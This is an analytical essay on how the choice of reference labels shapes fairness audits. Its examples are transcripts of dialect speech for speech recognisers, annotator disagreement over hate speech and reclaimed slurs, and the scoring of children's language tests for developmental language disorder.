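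Hiring Black transcribers may not be enough to fix the references. Jones and Kalbfeld report that race did not significantly affect the reporters' performance, and that one white reporter got stressed "been" right every time. But only about seven of the reporters, a quarter of the sample, were Black, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. An auditor could test prospective transcribers on recordings of the dialect, whatever their background or certificates.

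Even a transcriber who understands the dialect can do harm by rewriting it. Jones and Kalbfeld describe an appeal involving the sentence "he finna shoot me", which means "he is about to shoot me". A judge argued that the sentence had no clear tense and could have meant "he was finna shoot me". Speakers of African American English can drop "is" but not "was", so the missing verb shows the sentence is in the present tense. If a transcriber had supplied the wrong verb, an appeal court reading the record could not have noticed.

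### A rural–urban gap that disappeared

The best direct evidence that rewritten grammar can create a group gap comes from India, where Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, set out to repeat the audit by Koenecke and colleagues. They recorded conversational English from 112 rural and urban school and college students, who all spoke it as a second language, and ran the recordings through services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

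Freelance transcribers with experience of similar work produced the original reference transcripts. The research team then revised these in two rounds, first undoing the transcribers' grammar corrections, paraphrases and shortened sentences, then restoring missing fillers and half-spoken words. The services did much worse for rural students than for urban ones when scored against the original transcripts, but the difference disappeared when they were scored against the final ones, which gave an average error close to 10%.

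Only the rural students' error rates improved. These students' sentences more often had misplaced articles, unexpected prepositions or missing parts. The urban transcribers corrected these automatically, while the recognisers output the words as spoken. Suppose a student said "he go to the market in morning" and the transcriber typed "he goes to the market in the morning". A recogniser that reproduced the student's seven words exactly would have one substitution and one deletion against the eight-word reference, an error rate of 25%. These errors would not arise for a student who used standard grammar, because the transcriber would have nothing to correct.

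The transcribers had been told not to correct the grammar, so for this audit their corrections were errors rather than a different convention. Mishra and Gorana treat them as a problem of label quality. In the prescriptive labelling that Röttger and colleagues describe, the written instructions determine which labels are correct.

But many customers want clean transcripts like the ones these transcribers produced. If the customer had ordered them, "he goes to the market in the morning" would have been a legitimate reference, and the recogniser's 25% would have been the same. If transcribers broke their instructions, the auditor should correct the labels, as Mishra and Gorana did, but if two conventions are defensible, the auditor can report the gap under both. The transcribers' paraphrases are harder to defend, since even a clean transcript should keep the speaker's wording where it can.

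The study is small, and its brief report shows the rural and urban error rates only in a chart, without a statistical test of the difference. The researchers revised the references themselves and don't say whether they had seen the recognisers' output or knew where each student came from, either of which could have influenced their decisions about unclear words. The result also doesn't undermine the finding of Koenecke and colleagues, who still found a gap when Black and white speakers said identical phrases.

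### Separating pronunciation from grammar

Mojarad and Tang tested which features of African American English cause the most errors, using 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers in CORAAL. They looked at the null copula and consonant cluster reduction, which drops a final consonant so that "test" becomes "tes'". They used five recognisers: two versions of Kaldi (an older design with separate models for sound and language), two of wav2vec 2.0 (which learns mainly from untranscribed audio) and the smallest English-only Whisper. Overall error ranged from 28.5% for Whisper to 56.4% for the weaker Kaldi system, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to today's best products.

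Among utterances without any of the consonant clusters, those with a missing "is" or "are" had error rates 9.7 to 13.6 points higher than those with the verb present. Dropped consonants added at most about 3 points to an utterance's error rate, and for four of the five systems this effect disappeared when the researchers counted each utterance only once. When an utterance had both features, their effects seemed to add up without making each other worse, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate interaction.

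CORAAL's mixed convention affects both results. A recogniser that writes "tes" as pronounced makes an error because the reference uses the standard spelling. Mojarad and Tang noticed that wav2vec 2.0 often did this, and also wrote "dat" for "that", but they did not count the cases. Part of the small pronunciation effect may therefore come from scoring. For the null copula, the reference leaves out the verb as the speaker did, so a recogniser that adds "is" makes an error. References in standard grammar would reverse this scoring. The researchers did not examine what the systems wrote where the verb was missing, so it's unclear how much of the 10 to 14 points would remain with such references.

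Some of the grammar effect may also come from how the error rate is calculated. Leaving out "is" shortens the reference, so each mistake in the other words raises the rate more. One misheard word gives an error rate of a third for "she is happy" but half for "she happy". The statistical models adjusted for speakers' age and gender, but not for utterance length.

The pronunciation result has a different weakness, which is noisy coding. Software coded whether each speaker had dropped the consonant, and its labels matched one human annotator's on 64% of a sample and another's on 41%. The two annotators agreed with each other on only 60%. This noise could have made the measured effect of pronunciation smaller than the true one.

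Within each model family, the larger or better-trained model made fewer errors overall, but neither feature's effect consistently shrank. The study's data aren't enough to estimate how much either feature contributes to a racial gap, because they include no speakers from another group and only utterances where at least one of the features could occur.

### Second-language English

People speaking a second language hesitate and rephrase while they plan their sentences, so the treatment of disfluencies matters for them too. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, McGuire (2025) tested five recognisers on 26 minutes of recordings from 22 learners, who each told a story. McGuire used verbatim references throughout and ran each recogniser twice, once set to omit disfluencies and once set to keep them.

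The study uses the match error rate, which divides the number of errors by the number of correct words plus errors. The denominator includes insertions, so the rate can't exceed 100%.

| System | Disfluencies omitted | Disfluencies kept |
|---|---|---|
| Rev AI | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Speechmatics | 11.2% | 7.5% |
| Deepgram | 11.4% | 8.5% |
| AssemblyAI | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Whisper | 14.2% | 9.0% |

Every system did better when its output matched the style of the reference, and Whisper moved from last place to fourth. This probably overstates Whisper's improvement. Whisper has no setting for disfluencies, so McGuire gave it a text prompt instead, tried several versions and kept the one with the lowest error on these same recordings. That prompt contained "um" and "uh", but also "man", "woman", "suitcase" and "city", which may have helped Whisper recognise the story. Some earlier prompts made it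 output whole sentences that were not in the recordings.

The storytelling test had no native speakers, so it can't show whether the setting changes the gap between native and non-native speakers. McGuire did find a large gap when people read aloud. Four American and four Vietnamese speakers read the same 100 sentences, and the average error across the five systems was 0.7% for the American speakers and 14.3% for the Vietnamese speakers. Because both groups read identical text, as in the American audit's comparison of identical phrases, a difference in transcription convention can explain little of this gap.

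When learners misread a text aloud, an auditor can score the recogniser against the printed sentence or against what they said. McGuire points out that two earlier studies of Whisper used the printed text, so some of the errors they reported may have been the readers' own. A teacher might want that comparison to find where a student departed from the text, but in an audit it would count the learner's misreadings as the recogniser's errors.

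### Languages without one standard spelling

In some languages, two transcribers can hear the same words, write them all down and still produce different references. Arabic speakers write mainly in Modern Standard Arabic but talk in regional dialects, which have no official spelling. The annotation guidelines in *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) give an example of one Egyptian word, meaning "he does not say it", with more than 20 accepted spellings. They don't accept spellings that change the word, as leaving out one letter of the word for "asked" can do, and they treat swaps between letters that merely look alike as probable errors.

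A single reference transcript puts dialect speakers at a disadvantage when dialect words have more than one acceptable spelling. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong in both the standard language and a dialect, and spells another 10% of the dialect words in an acceptable way that differs from the reference. Its measured error rate would be 5% for the standard language and 15% for the dialect, although its actual error rate is 5% for both.

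In *Multi-Reference WER for Evaluating ASR for Languages with No Orthographic Rules*, Ali, Magdy and colleagues (2015) had five people transcribe each segment of speech and combined their versions for scoring. According to McNamara and colleagues, the measured error was always lower than with one reference, and fell further as more references were added. *Speech Recognition Challenge in the Wild* (2017) describes a later competition on Egyptian YouTube videos, whose organisers collected four transcripts of each video. They let the transcribers spell as they liked, because strict guidelines would have imposed a standard that Egyptian writers don't share.

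Most test sets still have only one reference. In *Dialectal Coverage And Generalization in Arabic Speech Recognition* (2024), all but two of the benchmarks had a single reference, and the researchers warn that error rates on those benchmarks look worse than they should. They also found that the "Syrian" portion of one collection was entirely in Modern Standard Arabic, so an auditor who relied on that label would measure the wrong group, even with several references.

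The problem affects current commercial systems too. Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues (2026), in *Sada-ASR*, compared their company's recogniser with 11 others on 120 hours of standard Arabic and eight dialects, using one reference per recording. Their system had the lowest error overall, 1.83 points below Microsoft's. But Microsoft's service writes numbers as digits and English words in Latin letters, and users can't turn this off. On recordings without numbers or English words, its lead over Microsoft fell to 0.74 points, and removing hesitation fillers as well reduced it to 0.49.

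On Lebanese speech, Microsoft's service had a word error rate of 23.05%, against 24.96% for Khaled and colleagues' system. They attribute the gap mostly to their system writing Lebanese words in standard Arabic forms and producing less verbatim transcripts. When they counted wrong letters instead of wrong words, their system had the lowest error rate of all 12 systems on Lebanese as well. A word that differs from the reference by one letter counts as a full error when counting words but only a small one when counting letters. However, counting letters doesn't show which forms a Lebanese reader would accept, and one wrong letter can still change the meaning.

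## Hate speech labels and reclaimed words

People who build hate speech datasets usually ask several people whether a post is offensive and keep the most common answer, because rereading the post won't settle the question the way replaying a recording can settle a doubt about a transcript. Auditors then treat that answer as correct when they count a classifier's false alarms.

### How a post becomes "offensive"

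*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) describes how researchers built five collections of labelled tweets. For one of them, released in 2017, the researchers searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech vocabulary. They paid crowdworkers to sort each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither, and told them to judge the whole tweet and its likely context, however offensive a single word might be. At least three workers judged each tweet, and the majority's choice became its label.

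The other four teams followed different conventions. One labelled tweets itself, using guidelines inspired by critical race theory, and a follow-up project recruited feminist and anti-racism activists. Another asked only whether a tweet was harassment. The last gave crowdworkers four choices: abusive, hateful, spam or normal. A tweet that counts as "offensive" in the first collection might be "normal" in the last, which has no "offensive" label.

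A majority vote also hides how close the vote was. The dataset stores "hateful" for a post that all three workers call hateful, and also for one that two call hateful and the third calls offensive. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, measured how often workers disagreed in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 405 of the 950 disputed test posts (42.6%), they split only between hateful and offensive. In the other 545, at least one worker called the post normal, so workers disagreed more often about whether a post was harmful than about how harmful it was.

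A classifier trained on the majority labels matched them on 80% of the undisputed test posts but only 58% of the disputed ones. On the disputed posts, 29% of its answers counted as errors but matched the label given by the one worker of three who dissented. Training on the share of votes for each label instead made no significant difference.

Muhumuza and colleagues think the workers had different thresholds for hate and were not simply misreading the posts. Workers highlighted the words that led to their decisions. Among pairs who split between hateful and offensive, 58% had more than half of their highlighted words in common. This overlap is suggestive, though two careless readers would probably both highlight a slur. The paper's title refers to "minority values", but the dataset doesn't record who the workers were, so it can't show that the outvoted ones belonged to any particular community.

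The threshold between hateful and offensive affects the size of a group gap. Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on the 2017 dataset and ran it on tweets from users whose vocabulary was typical of either Black or white neighbourhoods in the United States. It labelled 4.9% of the black-aligned tweets and 1.9% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech, a gap of 3.0 percentage points. Counting tweets labelled offensive as well raises the figures to 22.2% and 8.4% and widens the gap to 13.8 points, although the ratio stays at about 2.6 to 1.

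Classifiers trained on the five datasets flagged black-aligned tweets significantly more often than white-aligned ones in nine of 11 comparisons. The comparison tweets had no labels, so this tested demographic parity and can't show which flags were wrong. Some of the difference comes from vocabulary. A form of the n-word ending in "a" appeared in 2.25% of the black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. When the researchers compared only tweets containing either that word or "bitch", each in a separate comparison, the disparity usually shrank but did not disappear.

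### Telling annotators about the dialect

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) traced part of the problem to the labels. In the 2017 dataset, crowdworkers were more likely to call a tweet offensive the more its vocabulary resembled African American English (a correlation of 0.42). A classifier trained on those labels flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the white-aligned ones.

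The classifier's overall accuracy was nevertheless higher on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%, probably because the workers labeled so many of those tweets offensive that a classifier can be right most of the time by flagging nearly all of them. The false positive rate depends on the same labels, so it leaves out any friendly tweets that both the workers and the classifier wrongly called offensive.

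Sap and colleagues tested whether the workers would judge differently with more information. They had three separate sets of workers rate 1,351 tweets again. One set saw only the text. Another also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third was prompted to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

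| What workers were told | Could be offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both prompts significantly reduced the ratings on the first question, but only the prompt about race did so on the second. The wording of the question had a larger effect than the prompts. Among workers who saw only the text, asking "offensive to you" instead of "offensive to anyone" cut the share of "yes" answers by 15.6 percentage points.

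The experiment shows that the original labels depended on what workers knew or assumed about the author. It can't show which answers were right, since nobody asked the authors or a panel of people who speak the dialect. About 75% of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility the researchers raise.

The disparity has persisted since the classifiers of 2019. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that one widely used toxicity model scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. Such scores can also have effects outside moderation. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that automated quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American English from the text used to train language models.

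### Annotators' beliefs

When annotators judge the same post differently, an auditor needs to know why. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 people in the United States rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts were harmless remarks in African American English, and five were prejudiced, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". The researchers measured racist beliefs with an established questionnaire about denying racial inequality and resenting minorities.

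People who scored higher for racist beliefs rated the posts in African American English as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.089, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Their scores were not significantly linked to how offensive they found the posts. In a second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, the link with offensiveness fell just short of significance. Conservative politics predicted higher ratings more clearly.

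Annotators' race did not predict how offensive they found these posts, so an auditor can't assume that choosing annotators by race will change the labels. The same caution applies to the court reporters who transcribed the dialect.

Racist beliefs mattered far more for the prejudiced posts. People with higher scores rated these posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). The scores account for about a third of the variation in the racism ratings.

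Annotators with racist beliefs could produce labels that were consistent, repeatable and different from everyone else's, so an auditor who accepted any consistent viewpoint as a legitimate convention would have to accept theirs. Using their labels would also make a poor classifier look better, since a system that missed anti-Black posts would make the fewest errors when scored by people who saw nothing wrong with those posts. Results for Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, hint at this. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people who scored high for racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed significance, and the researchers call this part of the work a pilot. If the difference is real, an auditor who chose the reference labels most favourable to Perspective would choose those of the more prejudiced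 annotators.

A labelling therefore isn't legitimate just because it differs from another. The workers who learned a tweet's likely dialect had new information about what the tweet might mean, and a speaker of the dialect who recognises a friendly greeting has the same kind of information. Resentment towards Black people gives an annotator no information about a post. It also defeats the purpose of labelling hate speech, so a convention based on it doesn't meet the requirement of having a coherent purpose.

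Other differences are harder to judge. Annotators with more traditional values found swearing more offensive (correlation 0.25), even in a complaint about mosquito bites that "fucking hurt". A rule that treats such posts as offensive makes sense for a children's website but would be a poor definition of hate speech.

### Asking the people a slur targets

Members of the group that a reclaimed slur targets usually have the most relevant knowledge about its use. Dorn, Kezar and colleagues consulted them for *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*. From tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, the researchers selected uses of slurs that seemed harmless but that Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, had scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, then filled these with eight words, including "queer".

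Six gender-queer annotators labelled the posts, with two people judging each one. They judged each post twice, first assuming that the author belonged to the group the slur targets and then assuming that the author did not. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful from an in-group author and 82.4% harmful from an outsider. Part of that difference comes from the written definition they used, because most of its criteria, including pejorative slurs and negative stereotypes, applied only to outsiders.

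Dorn and colleagues then tested Detoxify, Perspective and three language models (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral). When they scored the models against the labels for in-group authors, none had a precision above 0.4, so at least 60% of the posts each one flagged were harmless. GPT-3.5, given no information about the author, had a precision of 0.18.

The paper doesn't report false positive rates, but its figures allow an estimate for 464 posts whose wording showed that the author was in the group. In one, the author writes about the group that "some of us are actually really dumb". The published detection rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that the annotators considered only 15 of these posts harmful. GPT-3.5 caught 14 of them with a precision of 0.05, so it must have flagged about 280 posts, including about 266 of the 449 harmless ones.

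| Model, not told who the author is | Harmful posts caught | Precision | Harmless posts flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14 of 15 | 0.05 | about 60% |
| Detoxify | 9 of 15 | 0.04 | about 50% |
| Llama 2 | 13 of 15 | 0.06 | about 45% |
| Mistral | 11 of 15 | 0.08 | about 30% |
| Perspective | 7 of 15 | 0.08 | about 20% |

Telling Llama 2 that a post's author was in the group and giving it four worked examples lowered its estimated false positive rate to about 15%, but it also flagged fewer of the harmful posts, 11 instead of 13.

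Dorn and colleagues conclude that models do worst on posts with clear signs of an in-group author, based on precision and a score that depends on it. But precision falls whenever harmful posts become rarer, even if a model flags the same share of harmless ones, so the comparison doesn't show that models were more likely to flag harmless posts in this group. The rates in the table are also higher than a moderator should expect on ordinary posts, because the researchers chose tweets that Detoxify had scored as toxic.

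The problem persists in newer models. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested a small version of Qwen3Guard, a safety model released in 2025, on HateCheck, a public set of test posts. It flagged 52% of the harmless posts with reclaimed slurs. It therefore got 48% right, some improvement on the four models tested in 2021, which got about 18% to 40% right. Qwen3Guard's makers built it to screen requests to language models, not to moderate hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for a moderation company.

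The labels in such test sets can also be disputed. Sabadin and colleagues report that native French speakers judged 55% of one group of supposedly harmless French test posts to be hateful.

### Disagreement inside a community

An auditor can use "the community's label" as a reference only if the community's members agree reasonably well. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* with 21 annotators recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning. Each person annotated 100 posts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed (the n-word, the homophobic f-word or "bitch"). The paper gives conflicting numbers of annotators for each word, but its counts of missing answers are consistent with six for the n-word, six for the f-word and nine for "bitch".

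The annotators answered seven questions about each post, including whether the slur was derogatory and whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech. They answered the question about reporting twice, for an in-group author and for an outsider. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here D_o is how often two people disagree about the same post, and D_e is how often two answers drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ. Suppose 40% of all answers are "report". Two random answers then differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). If two people judging the same post differ 40% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.48, or about 0.17. Alpha is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and Chance and colleagues treat 0.80 as high.

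| Question | f-word | n-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Report it, if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it, if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| Average reported for all questions | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The averages appear to include questions that matter less to an audit, such as an optional one about secondary context, and they understate how well annotators agreed on reporting in-group authors for the n-word. Even so, 0.17 is very low, since it means the annotators disagreed only about a sixth less than they would have by chance.

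The alpha of −0.06 for outsiders using the n-word may be low because annotators almost all agreed that these posts should be reported. If 95% of all answers were "report", two random answers would differ only 9.5% of the time, so people could agree on about 90% of posts and still have an alpha near zero. The low alphas for in-group authors are harder to explain this way, because the same annotators all agreed about whether a slur was being reclaimed on only 11% to 13% of posts, even when the researchers merged the two types of reclamation they had asked about.

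Some of the disagreement came from missing context. Annotators saw only the text, without the author's profile, the rest of the conversation or any replies. One post said that women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, another thought it was nonsense, and they labelled its context differently. Some posts used the b-word for an actual dog, and others used the f-word in its British sense of a cigarette. Showing annotators the whole conversation might resolve cases like these, so the low alphas don't all reflect different views about reclaimed words.

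But interviews with seven of the annotators also revealed differences that more context would not remove. One trans interviewee had not reclaimed the f-word and thought of it as belonging to cisgender gay men. The study counted LGBTQIA+ people as one in-group for that word, but this person considered themselves outside that group.

The sample of six annotators is too small to show how any community divides, because one person with unusual views is in five of the 15 pairs. The annotators came from networks of AI researchers, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that the results apply more widely. A small sample can still show that sharing an identity doesn't guarantee agreement, which is their main point.

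Other researchers have found much better agreement. Dorn and colleagues had two annotators judge each post, and the annotators' kappa was 0.80 for in-group authors and 0.60 for outsiders. In *SLAyiNG* (2025), a community-checked dataset of queer slang, agreement about harmful speech was moderate to high, though its examples cover 316 slang terms and not just three heavily contested slurs.

The instructions probably explain much of the contrast. The gender-queer annotators applied a detailed definition that specified how the author's identity should affect the answer. The researchers also discarded 88 posts on which the two annotators gave opposite labels. Chance and colleagues gave no training and asked people what they would want. Röttger and colleagues' experiment showed the same contrast between detailed guidelines and personal opinions.

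An auditor can therefore get consistent labels from members of a community by giving them a rule, but the labels then depend on who wrote the rule. Without a rule, there may be no single community label to enforce. The earlier example of 100 posts with a reclaimed slur assumed that in-group annotators agreed on which 20 were offensive. If they don't, the classifier's false positive rate depends on which annotators the auditor asks.

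A system can still match a divided community's judgements poorly. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's score for each post with the share of annotators who would report it. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 if the author was in-group and 0.14 if the author was an outsider, so Perspective's scores were much closer to the annotators' judgements of outsiders' posts. It gave none of the 100 posts a score below 0.40. For the f-word, the two differences were almost equal (0.31 and 0.30), and for the b-word, Perspective was slightly closer to the annotators' judgements of in-group authors (0.18 against 0.22). The comparison assumes that a score of 0.7 should mean that 70% of annotators would report the post, but Perspective's scores may not be designed that way.

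## Children's language tests and medical labels

The answer key to a children's language test is also a set of reference labels. It determines the child's score, and a low score can lead a speech therapist to diagnose developmental language disorder. Children with this condition have poor language skills for their age, although their hearing and nonverbal reasoning are normal. Older studies call the condition specific language impairment.

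Many of these tests are norm-referenced, meaning the therapist compares the child's score with those of other children of the same age. On the fourth edition of the Clinical Evaluation of Language Fundamentals (CELF-4), a score of 85 or less puts a child in roughly the lowest 16%. A cut-off's sensitivity is the share of children with the disorder that it flags, and its specificity is the share of children without the disorder that it clears. The test's manual, cited in *Spoken Word Learning in Children With Developmental Language Disorder or Dyslexia*, gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 82% for a cut-off of 85.

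The tests include many questions about tense and agreement because children with the disorder tend to leave out word endings and small verbs. A six-year-old who speaks standard American English and often says "yesterday he walk" may need help. The sentence is grammatical in African American English, and a typically developing child who speaks that dialect uses such forms some of the time. An answer key that accepts only "walked" marks both children wrong. According to *The Growth of Complex Syntax in School-Age African American Children*, researchers have documented for more than 30 years that standardised tests underestimate the abilities of children who speak a dialect.

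### Three ways to mark an answer

*Marking of Tense and Agreement in Language Samples by Children* (Oetting, Rivière and colleagues, 2021) illustrates three scoring methods with the past tense of "eat".

| Child's answer | Unmodified | Modified | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ate | Correct | Correct | Tense marked |
| ated, had ate | Wrong | Correct | Tense marked |
| eat | Wrong | Correct | Tense not marked |
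| eats, "I don't know" | Wrong | Wrong | Left out |

Unmodified scoring accepts only the standard form, but many test manuals recommend modified scoring, which accepts everything the child's dialect allows. For example, the manual for the fifth edition of the CELF gives a speaker of African American English full credit for answering "Tell me, who is sleepy?" with "They is", according to *Examining the Utility of Scoring Modifications as a Culturally Responsive Approach* (Johnson, King-St. Remy and Smith, 2024), a review published by the test's publisher.

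Strategic scoring also treats "eat" as a legitimate form, but it measures how often the child marks tense at all:

$$\text{strategic score} = \frac{\text{marked forms}}{\text{marked forms} + \text{unmarked forms}}$$

In *Using Dialect Discovery Worksheets to Learn About Children's Linguistic Strengths and Weaknesses*, Moland and Oetting list the answers that four kindergartners who speak African American English gave to 64 questions. The paper reports only the strategic scores, but its counts are enough to calculate the other two scores.

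| Child | Standard forms | Marked dialect forms | Unmarked forms | Unusable answers | Unmodified | Modified | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyson (typical) | 36 | 18 | 10 | 0 | 56% | 100% | 84% |
| Tia (typical) | 20 | 13 | 30 | 1 | 31% | 98% | 52% |
| Devin (disorder) | 2 | 3 | 41 | 18 | 3% | 72% | 11% |
| Destiny (disorder) | 5 | 0 | 50 | 9 | 8% | 86% | 9% |

Tia left tense unmarked in nearly half of her usable answers, while Devin and Destiny did so in about nine out of ten of theirs. Modified scoring does not count that difference. Devin and Destiny get lower modified scores than Tia only because they more often failed to produce a usable sentence, for example by saying a verb on its own.

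### When every dialect form counts as correct

Hendricks and Adlof (2017), in *Language assessment with children who speak nonmainstream dialects*, scored the CELF-4 with and without modifications for 299 second graders, of whom 167 were White and 106 African American. The modifications raised the scores of children who spoke African American English and weakened the link between dialect use and low scores. They also made both a flag and a pass weaker evidence of whether a child had a disorder.

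*Specific Language Impairment in African American English and Southern White English* (Oetting, Berry and colleagues, 2019) gives figures from this work for 77 children who spoke African American English. The last two columns of the table apply those figures to an imaginary 1,000 children, 80 of whom have the disorder, a rate close to that in the schools where Oetting's team worked.

| Scoring and cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Disorders missed | Typical children flagged |
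|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, 1 SD below average | 0.88 | 0.48 | 10 | 478 |
| Unmodified, 1.5 SD below | 0.76 | 0.67 | 19 | 304 |
| Modified, 1 SD below | 0.63 | 0.63 | 30 | 340 |
| Modified, 1.5 SD below | 0.53 | 0.73 | 38 | 248 |

Without modifications, the cut-off of 85, one standard deviation (SD, 15 points) below the mean, wrongly flagged more than half of the typical children, far more than expected from the manual's figures. With the same cut-off, modified scoring would wrongly flag 138 fewer children but miss 20 more with the disorder. Some therapists might accept that trade. But unmodified scoring with a cut-off of 1.5 SD below the mean would produce fewer errors of both kinds than modified scoring at 1 SD. The modifications therefore not only made the test less strict but also removed information that helped to identify the disorder. With only 77 children, though, the difference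 between sensitivities of 0.76 and 0.63 may depend on very few of them.

The 2019 study by Oetting and colleagues compared all three methods on the same answers from 106 kindergartners in rural Louisiana. Seventy spoke African American English and 36 spoke Southern White English, a dialect that also allows some unmarked forms. Half of the children in each dialect group had the disorder. The children watched short videos and described them, with prompts such as "Watch the girl dye an egg". For each method, the researchers found the cut-off that best separated the children with the disorder from those without it.

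| Scoring | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Disorders missed (of 53) | Typical children flagged (of 53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 47% | 0.81 | 0.68 | 10 | 17 |
| Modified | 93% | 0.51 | 0.81 | 26 | 10 |
| Strategic | 61% | 0.72 | 0.77 | 15 | 12 |

Modified scoring missed about half of the children with the disorder. It would have classified Tyson, Tia, Devin and Destiny correctly, while both other methods would have wrongly flagged Tia. But it would have caught Devin and Destiny because their answers were unusable, and many other children with the disorder produced usable sentences.

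Strategic and unmodified scoring each classified 79 of the 106 children correctly. Strategic scoring had five fewer false alarms but missed five more children with the disorder. Its advantage is clearer in the average scores, which show how much each method separates the dialects and how much it separates children with and without the disorder.

| Scoring | Typical, Southern White English | Typical, African American English | Disorder, African American English |
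|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 82% | 54% | 29% |
| Modified | 97% | 95% | 91% |
| Strategic | 91% | 71% | 43% |

Among typical children, the gap between the dialects was 28 percentage points with unmodified scoring, 20 with strategic scoring and 2 with modified scoring. Among speakers of African American English, modified scoring also shrank the difference between typical children and those with the disorder from 25 points to 4, while strategic scoring increased it to 28. An auditor who looked only at the gap between the dialects would choose modified scoring and miss this effect.

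The effect was even stronger in ordinary conversation. In a 2021 study, Oetting and colleagues recorded the same children playing with an examiner for 20 to 30 minutes. Almost everything the children said was acceptable in their dialect, so the average modified score was 98% or 99% in every group. Modified scoring had a sensitivity of 0.43 and a specificity of 0.64, and it classified 54% of the children correctly, only slightly better than a coin toss. Strategic scoring had a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.74.

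Accepting every dialect form therefore does cause testers to miss real disorders, at least with these tests and these children. Each unmarked "eat" is a legitimate answer, but a child who almost never marks tense may still need help. The same problem can affect any lenient reference applied to one answer at a time. If an auditor accepts both "she happy" and "she is happy" as transcripts of every such sentence, whichever the speaker said, a speech recogniser that always drops "is" would get full marks. Best-match scoring, which compares an output with the closest acceptable reference, carries this risk too.

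### Choosing which forms to accept

Researchers have used "strategic" for two different methods. In a 2016 sentence-repetition task, Oetting and colleagues accepted three dialect forms and counted all others as errors. The accepted forms were "is" for "are", "was" for "were", and a missing "-s" on verbs such as "walks". Earlier studies had found that these three varied with a child's dialect but not consistently with the disorder. This method separates dialect from disorder item by item, while the later one measures how often a child marks tense.

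The repetition task had a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.85. For speakers of African American English, the figures were 0.89 and 0.86, though the sensitivity fell to 0.77 when the researchers recalculated it with the method from their 2019 study. The task differed from the later ones in ways other than scoring, so the choice of forms alone may not explain its better results.

That choice may also need revising. In the 2019 study, typical speakers of African American English used the verbal "-s" in 57% of sentences about a single event, compared with 30% for speakers of the dialect with the disorder. A missing "-s" may therefore be some evidence of the disorder, and a test that always accepts it would lose that evidence.

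Another option is to set a different cut-off for each dialect. For irregular past-tense verbs, the best cut-offs were 50% for African American English and 71% for Southern White English, so a child who scored 60% would pass as a speaker of African American English but not as a speaker of Southern White English. Oetting and colleagues point out that some tests already have separate norms for boys and girls. Even with separate cut-offs, the test was less accurate for speakers of African American English (sensitivity 0.74, specificity 0.77) than for speakers of Southern White English (0.89 for both). All of these figures are below 0.90, which the researchers describe as the usual standard, and they advise against diagnosing a child from these tasks alone. The true accuracy is probably lower, because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same children they then classified.

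All these figures also depend on another reference, the test used to decide which children had the disorder. For the Oetting studies, this was the syntax section of the Diagnostic Evaluation of Language Variation, which uses only structures that standard and African American English share. This avoids penalising dialect, but the test still misclassifies some children, so some of the 26 whom modified scoring "missed" may not have had a disorder. Such errors matter less when comparing the three methods, since all three were judged against the same diagnoses.

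### Knee pain and X-ray grades

In medicine, the patient's own report can be an alternative to a professional's label. Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than other patients whose X-rays radiologists judge to show equally severe disease. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress. Another is that the standard scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, misses features of the knee that cause pain. Leskovec and colleagues tested this second explanation in 2021, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

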